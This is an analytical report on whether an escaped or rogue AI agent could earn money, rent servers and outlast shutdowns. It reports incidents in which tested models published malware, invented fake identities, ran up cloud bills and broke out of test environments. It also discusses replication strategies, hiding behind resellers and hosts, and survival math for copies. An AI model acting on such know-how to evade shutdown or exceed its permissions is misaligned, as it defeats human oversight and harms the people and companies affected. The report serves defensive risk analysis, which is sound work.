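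*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could make AI systems hard to control. Three of the reviewers rated whether each study measured what it was supposed to, covered the whole skill, and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. The review called the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies of it pointed in opposite directions. The label describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

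Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous AI abilities under realistic conditions. A fully realistic test of whether an agent can rent and keep servers would mean letting it deceive real companies, spend real money and set up copies of itself that the researchers might not be able to find again.

### Could an agent earn the rent?

The best evidence on whether AI agents could earn money lawfully is the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often they complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

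This is a large improvement in one year, but the score measures the quality of the work, not what anyone would pay the agent for it. The test supplies the projects, while a freelancer also has to find clients, agree on a price, handle complaints and have somewhere to receive the money. But the score could also understate how many projects an agent could sell, because some clients would accept work below a professional's standard if it were cheap enough.

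Suppose an agent runs its own model on a server with eight H200 chips, at Jarvislabs' price of $26,400 a month, and earns $200 for each project a client accepts. It needs 132 accepted projects a month to pay the rent. If clients accept 41.3% of its work, it has to complete about 320 projects a month, or 11 a day. If they accept 21%, it has to complete about 630 a month. An agent might be able to work that quickly, but even at the higher acceptance rate it would also have to find 11 new clients a day while most of its earlier clients were refusing to pay.

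The agent would probably not have a model as good as Fable 5.2 either. Anthropic doesn't let people download that model, so an agent running its own copy would need stolen weights or a weaker open-weight model. The $200 figure may also be too optimistic. A client who can buy the same work directly from an AI company has little reason to pay a stranger much more for it, so prices should fall for the projects that agents do well.

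An agent would spend much less on servers if it didn't run its own model. Its software could run on a $25-a-month VPS and send requests to a model hosted by an AI company. One $200 project would then pay for eight months of the server, though not for the use of the model. But the AI company could read the requests and close the account, so the agent would keep running only until the company noticed it and chose to act.

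### Two agents that needed accounts

The clearest attempt by an agent to get money on the live internet happened during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the test, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

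The agent set out to publish a malicious program on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. It needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. It looked for a free number and found none. It then tried to pay for one, using credentials for online payment services and searching for cryptocurrency, but failed. It finally found another email provider, opened the PyPI account and published the program.

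The program was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. The agent had failed to pay for a phone number, but it was able to use other people's computers without paying. An agent that can do this may not need to rent servers, although the owners of hacked machines have good reason to remove it.

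This was a single run, and the agent stopped looking for money once it found a free alternative, so its failure is little evidence of what a more persistent attempt would achieve. The run does cast some doubt on another claim in the February review, that agents reliably failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. According to Anthropic's later assessment, this run and six others in which Claude models attacked real systems each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which is still far short of keeping a server for months.

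Agents in UK AISI's *Incident Report* went further in inventing people. The report covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. Agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations, spread across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

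In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. The behavior lasted from July 25 to July 28, and AISI shut down the runs within about an hour of noticing it.

Neither incident required the agent to open a paid cloud account. Basic accounts at PyPI and GitHub are free, whereas cloud companies normally ask for a payment method. Judging by these two cases, agents in mid-2026 would have had more trouble paying for a server than making up a name to rent it under.

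### Servers on somebody else's account

Agents can already start servers on real clouds when they have access to an account. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent whose operator asked it to scan a hobbyist network. In May 2026, it started five large servers at Amazon without asking for approval, although a VPS costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. The bill for 24 hours was $6,531.30, which Amazon later reduced to $1,894.

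The bill is oddly high for five servers. If they had accounted for all of it, each would have cost about $54 an hour, more than CoreWeave charges to rent eight H200 GPUs. Most of the money probably went on something else, such as moving data.

In another case, Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a computer problem. Smith (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services He Never Asked For* that the agent fixed it but also signed Posta up for Amazon cloud services. Posta wasn't sure what else the agent had touched.

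Both stories come from minor outlets, but they are plausible because coding agents routinely set up servers. They are the closest known cases to an agent renting servers without its owner's approval. Neither agent was trying to keep itself running. The bills went to people who could find out what had happened and close the services, so the agents didn't have to pay for the servers themselves or keep them from being shut down, which would be the two hardest steps for an agent on its own.

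### Copying the model and replacing what is lost

A rogue agent that rents a server also needs a model to run on it. It can legally download an open-weight model, and UK AISI cites estimates from late 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. An agent built on a closed model would have to steal the weights or switch to a different model, and if it switched, it's debatable whether the same agent would have survived. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tested agents that copied themselves to machines by breaking into them, which avoids the need to rent.

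The agent also has to expect shutdowns. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a mostly conceptual paper, describes a "replication-persistent" agent that treats every server as disposable, much as an agile bulletproof host does. The agent starts new servers, transfers its keys and memory to them, and carries on. The paper gives a simple condition for this to work:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which the agent creates new copies, and λ_takedown is the rate at which it loses them.

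Suppose that, on average, each copy of an agent creates another every 10 days and lasts 20 days before someone shuts it down. The copying rate is 0.10 per day and the shutdown rate is 0.05, so the expected number of copies grows by about 5% a day and doubles about every two weeks. An agent that starts with one copy still has a 50% chance of dying out (0.05 / 0.10), because the first few copies may go offline before they replace themselves. If it starts with ten copies, the chance falls to about 0.1% (0.5^10).

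That calculation assumes that shutdowns are independent. If all ten copies use one payment card, a provider can remove them together, as Google did with the accounts behind GRIDTIDE. The calculation also ignores rent, which doubles every two weeks if the number of copies does. Nobody has measured either rate for a real agent.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to this situation. Agents have to keep a service running while an automated process periodically shuts down parts of it to free up resources. In an earlier version, agents could keep the service available by expanding it in place. The new version is meant to test whether they copy themselves elsewhere when threatened with termination.

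This is a sensible way to study replacement, but it doesn't test whether the agent can find and pay a new provider. The results can also be hard to interpret. An engineer asked to keep a service running would start extra copies too, so an agent that does so may only be following instructions.

In one small example from the live internet, an agent's accounts outlasted the agent itself. During the AISI incident, an agent left public messages on GitHub explaining to other agents working on the same exercise how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. Reusing an account saves the next agent from opening one, but these accounts were free, and GitHub and AISI could clean them up once they knew about them.

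### Launched on purpose or out of control?

People could deliberately launch an agent to earn its own money and rent its own servers. *Self-Sovereign Agent* puts this at the top of its scale, where the agent funds itself, replaces its servers and updates its own code, and whoever launched it no longer directs it. Even though someone launched it deliberately, it would count as a rogue agent once no responsible person could stop it.

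A person who sets up an agent to run on its own can supply what agents find hardest to get. That person could open the cloud account with a real passport, attach a card and pay the first month's rent. The agent would then need to manage the servers and earn enough to keep paying for them, which is much closer to what agents can already do. An agent that escaped from a company's test would start with none of this help, and people would probably be looking for it.

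No escaped agent has been publicly confirmed to have rented a server, but agents have got out of test environments. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic found that in its own three incidents, no model had copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. The agents were still working on the exercises their testers had set.

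Anthropic first described these incidents as mostly operational failures, because the models had false information about where they were. It later took a harsher view, concluding that the models had ignored evidence that their targets were real and pursued the task recklessly. When researchers recreated such a situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the company found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task. A rogue agent renting servers to stay running would need such a goal, unless somebody had told it to stay running.

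Milder cases have occurred outside security exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) groups them into four categories. Claude models exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal.

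Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide through an online tip form while making up and performing example tasks on random web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts and making purchases, but not submitting forms. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied with its monitoring.

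None of the four categories involves renting or keeping a server. Running commands on someone else's server comes closest, but using a machine briefly is very different from keeping control of it. Ordinary users' agents have caused similar trouble. TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* describes an Australian case from August 2026 in which an agent exploited a flaw in a gym's live booking system to jump the queue.

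After the July incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from its testing and training for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four security incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) separately covers the nine Mythos 5 runs at AISI.

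This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models did not break into many other systems during its own tests. It is weaker evidence about whether they rented servers, because a small server paid for with a valid card might not have looked serious enough to report. The search also didn't cover agents run by Anthropic's customers, or open-weight models running on other people's machines.

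## Would the same camouflage work for a rogue AI agent?

A bulletproof host survives by renting from many companies and replacing each server it loses. If an AI agent ever manages to rent servers for itself, it could try the same thing. This would probably protect the agent's small servers about as well as it protects a criminal's. It would give much less protection to the machines that run the agent's model, at least while AI chips remain scarce and expensive.

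### METR's scenario

The best-known account of how an agent might get that far is *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which Clymer, Wijk and Barnes wrote in November 2024 for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In their scenario, somebody steals or publishes the weights of a capable model (the numbers that make up the model), or the model escapes. Its copies earn money, for instance through email scams, and spend it on AI chips. They spread across many small, hidden clusters, so police who find one cluster don't find the rest. Eventually there are enough copies to do serious harm.

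Clymer and colleagues saw no decisive barrier to this. They thought the authorities probably could not easily shut down most of a population of rogue agents dispersed this way.

METR does not appear to have revised the scenario, but it has since studied a different one. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses "rogue deployments" inside AI companies, where an agent uses its developer's own computers without permission. Such an agent already has chips, so it doesn't need a payment card or a passport. It also doesn't need a desire to survive, because developers train models to be very aggressive about solving the problems they receive, and more computing power helps with that.

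Later work is at least as pessimistic about shutting down escaped agents. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), switching off servers becomes ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) classes the release of autonomous AI models as "almost impossible" to reverse, but adds that some agents might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development.

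For dangerous rogue agents, Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, such as shutting down the global internet or using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. Even those might fail because some data centers have shielding.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the lack of a central authority. Each company can switch off the copies on its own machines, but nobody can order all the companies to do so. The same lack of authority let one of MaxiDed's merchants rent from 276 providers.

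### The skeptics' case

Some recent skepticism concerns agents that would take over computers instead of renting them. In *Import AI 467*, Clark (2026) describes a prototype virus that runs its AI model on the graphics chips of the machines it infects. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman suggested in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from spreading across cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes.

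In one experiment, Zhou and Freeman split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory for it. The model produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a second, so a 500-token reply would take about 21 minutes. In another experiment, an AI worm had to copy itself through eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model, was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match it by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

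Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux project, replied that the experiment was "engineered to succeed." He objected that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login (Nolan, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, 2026). Another limit is that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server (The Dispute Index, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026).

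Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes a similar reaction to an earlier study of self-copying models. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly pointed out that malware has copied itself for decades, but knew of nobody who had done it "in the wild" with local language models. The servers in that study also had deliberately planted flaws.

Kurtzer and O'Reilly are right about what the experiments showed. But Zhou and Freeman stated the main limits themselves and said the missing logins made their result an upper bound. Their main claim is a forecast, and a simplified experiment can't settle whether it is right.

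Agents' inability to complete long tasks is a weaker objection than it used to be. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, with a 50% success rate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* compares this with an estimate that autonomous replication would need tasks lasting weeks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a METR finding that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that rate has held, the figure would have reached about 36 hours, nearly a full working week, by December 2026, and would reach two working weeks four or five months later.

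Other skeptics accept that an agent could copy itself but doubt that it would matter much. They expect it to live on the fringes of society and spend much of its effort avoiding shutdown. AI companies would have far more chips and keep building better models. Those models would compete with the agent for paid work, and defenders would use them to fix the security flaws it needed. An agent large enough to do real damage would be spending enough money for banks and police to notice. Meanwhile, companies are deliberately giving millions of copies of other models access to sensitive systems, where misbehavior could matter more.

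This is a good argument that a small rogue population wouldn't take over the world, but a much weaker one that anyone would manage to shut the population down. MaxiDed never came close to competing with Amazon, but it sold servers to abusers for seven years.

No agent is known to have fully escaped. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) reports that agents have broken into systems and broken out of a developer's control, and treats full escape as a separate category that remains hypothetical "but perhaps nearby."

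### Which advantages would an agent share?

Most of what protects a bulletproof host would also protect an agent's cheap servers. Its chips, accounts and money are more exposed.

| What helps a bulletproof host | Would it help an agent? |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of companies rent out ordinary servers | Yes for small servers, but much less for AI chips |
| Hosts are slow to act on complaints | Yes, if anyone complains |
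| Each company sees only its own customers | Yes |
| A front-end server costs about $35 to replace | Yes, but it can't run a large model |
| A real person can open accounts and pay | Only if a person helps the agent or sells to it |
| Its files are easy to move | Mostly, even for a large model |
| Governments take months or years to act | Probably less, once officials know what they are dealing with |

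The main server is the weak point of any operation that hides behind redirectors, and for an agent it is also the most expensive part. A criminal might pay $146 a month for one, while an agent running a trillion-parameter model needs a server with eight H200 chips, which costs about $26,400 a month at Jarvislabs' price. Nolan reports that some of the largest models are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a 5-trillion-parameter model would take up 5,000 GB, so a single copy would need five of these servers, at $132,000 a month.

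An agent that relied on a model hosted by an AI company would need only a cheap VPS, and could move between hosts as easily as any of MaxiDed's customers. But the AI company could stop every copy at once by refusing the agent's requests, no matter how many hosting companies the copies used.

The size of its model may not stop an agent from moving quickly between hosts. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 TB. Copying that much data over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about two and a quarter hours (8 trillion bits / 1 billion bits per second), while the raided Dutch host took a median of 48 hours to contact a customer about a complaint. An agent that uses an open-weight model can also download it again from a public site, but one that depends on stolen weights has to keep a private copy and loses the model for good if defenders find the last copy.

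Identity checks and payments are a larger obstacle, because as of early 2026 models could not reliably pass such checks. But an agent wouldn't have to deceive a cloud company if it could buy from a reseller that already had accounts there. The reseller MaxiDed accepted bitcoin, and its customers never dealt with the companies that owned the servers.

That would leave the agent dependent on a criminal business. Such a host can keep the money, demand extra fees or disappear. If police seize its database, as they did with MaxiDed, they may learn about every server the agent rented there. Nobody is known to resell GPU servers this way.

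A strong official response could also reduce the number of willing sellers. Few bulletproof hosts accept terrorist content, even though many tolerate botnets. If hosting a rogue AI attracted as much police attention as terrorism does, many hosts would probably refuse it too.

But governments would first have to recognize the agent, and the record with criminals is discouraging. Funnull kept one Amazon address for seven months in 2025, the year the US sanctioned it. Officials would also have fewer ways to pressure an agent. Police can arrest a host's operator, who may then give up passwords or close the business. If an agent has no operator, police have nobody to arrest and can only stop it by finding its copies.

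### Would anyone complain?

Defenders find most criminal servers through the harm they do. For example, a bank notices a copy of its login page, or a mail provider receives spam. Servers with fewer victims are harder to find, which is partly why abuse feeds missed most of MaxiDed's addresses.

An agent that ran its own model and did lawful freelance work might cause no complaints, so a hosting company would have little reason to investigate it. Its servers could then last for as long as it paid the rent.

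Such an agent would struggle to earn enough, though. Even one as good as the best current model might need about 320 projects a month to pay for one GPU server. It could stay quiet if a rich backer paid its bills, but investigators could then look for the backer.

Crime might pay better, and METR's scenario relies on it, but it creates victims who can complain. Even so, their complaints may not concern the most important machine, the server running the model. A company that falls for an email scam can report the sender's address and the bank account that received the money, but it knows nothing about that server. Investigators would have to trace the server from the email and bank accounts, as they do when a criminal uses redirectors.

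A quiet agent is also less urgent to remove because it is not currently harming anyone. It may not be breaking any law, apart from signing up under a false name. But it could later turn to crime or sabotage, and by then it might have many more copies.

### A simple model of survival

The copies' survival depends on the agent making new ones faster than it loses old ones, according to *Self-Sovereign Agent*. For illustration, if each copy creates another at a rate of 0.3 a month and defenders shut it down at a rate of 0.2 a month, a copy makes a new one about every three months and lasts five months on average. Nobody has measured either rate.

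Let q be the probability that one copy and all its descendants eventually die out. The next thing to happen to the copy is either a shutdown, with probability d/(b + d), or the creation of a second copy, with probability b/(b + d). If there is a second copy, both families have to die out, which has probability q². Therefore:

q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b. When b is larger than d, the smaller one, d/b, is the right answer. A single copy's family then has a 67% chance of dying out (0.2 / 0.3). For a population that starts with n independent copies, the chance is:

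(d/b)^n = (0.2 / 0.3)^10 ≈ 1.7% for ten copies

With three copies instead of ten, it would be about 30%, so defenders gain a lot by acting early.

They can also gain a lot from a moderate increase in speed. In the next table, b stays at 0.3 and only how long a copy lasts changes.

| Average life of a copy | Shutdown rate d, per month | Chance that all ten families die out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 0.10 | 0.002% |
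| 5 months | 0.20 | 1.7% |
| 4 months | 0.25 | 16% |
| 3.6 months | 0.28 | 50% |
| 3.3 months or less | 0.30 or more | 100% |

Shortening the average life from 5 months to 3.6 raises the chance of success from 1.7% to 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* is therefore too pessimistic in calling server shutdowns ineffective, because they work if they happen often enough. But the process can be slow. If d were 0.4, the population would certainly die out eventually, but the chance of this happening would be only 36% within a year and 78% within two.

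The formula assumes that defenders find each copy separately. That assumption fails if all the copies share something that exposes them together, such as a payment account. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that somebody notices the account and shuts down everything connected to it. However many copies there are, this alone gives the population a 46% chance of disappearing within a year (1 − 0.95^12) and a 71% chance within two.

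Copies of one agent may well have more in common than a criminal's servers do, because they run the same model and follow the same instructions. Communication between the copies can also link them. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that runaway bots coordinated on the internet in at least one case that summer. In UK AISI's cybersecurity exercise, agents left public messages on GitHub for later agents, and investigators could read those messages too.

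A shared trait may expose only some of the copies. If defenders remove nine out of ten and miss the last, it and its descendants still have a one in three chance of surviving indefinitely. Removing the nine is worthwhile because it raises the chance of extinction from 1.7% to 67%, but defenders still have to keep looking for the tenth.

The model also holds both rates constant, but they would change. The rate of copying would fall if the agent ran out of money or chips. Ten copies would cost $264,000 a month at Jarvislabs' price, and the expected number of copies would double about every seven months. The shutdown rate would probably rise as more copies attracted more attention, so growth might level off, as skeptics expect.

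On the other hand, the agent could get better at copying itself. In the Anthropic experiments, the first generation of small models completed the setup task 45% of the time. Later generations, which could read notes left by earlier copies, succeeded up to 84% of the time, according to Nolan. Copies running on insecure household devices would also need no paid hosting, and Zhou and Freeman think their number might double within days.

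### What would defenders have to notice?

Many honest customers use agents to set up and manage their servers, so a hosting company can't identify a rogue agent just by noticing that software is operating a server. The company needs to know whether a person is responsible for the account and can stop the agent.

A provider could afford to check the identity of every customer who rents a whole GPU server, even if it kept renting out small servers with few questions. A $33 identity check would use up months of revenue from a cheap VPS, but it is only about 0.1% of one month's rent for eight H200s, so the provider wouldn't have to change its prices much. It would also have to make customers identify anyone they sublease the machine to, or the agent could rent from a customer who had already passed the check.

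Other companies would see different signs. A company that hosts an AI model could notice many accounts sending similar requests from an agent with no apparent owner. A payment company might see one account paying for servers at a dozen providers. If a model escaped or its weights were stolen, its developer would probably be the first to know and would know what to look for.

All of these companies could act under their existing terms of service, without waiting for a court or a new law. Their main difficulty would be acting together. Yalishanda's front-end servers were spread across 19 hosting companies, and a population of agents could be just as scattered. If each company closed accounts only as it noticed them, the remaining agents would have time to replace the ones it removed.

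Somebody would have to collect the evidence and warn all the companies at once. National cybersecurity agencies such as CISA would be better placed to coordinate this than the developer, because they already send warnings to providers and work with their counterparts abroad, though most could only ask foreign companies to help. The developer is also a candidate, since *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that the agents' actions are still attributable to the organization that deployed them. But a developer may be reluctant to admit what has happened, and it has no authority over a hosting company in another country.

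Governments could prepare by tracking AI chips. Barnett says most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, and recommends fitting new chips with a mechanism that confirms their location. Barnett also wants governments to limit direct sales of chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent from large clouds instead. This would make it harder for an agent to hide on its own hardware. But a chip's location doesn't reveal who is renting the chip, so cloud providers would still have to know who their customers are.
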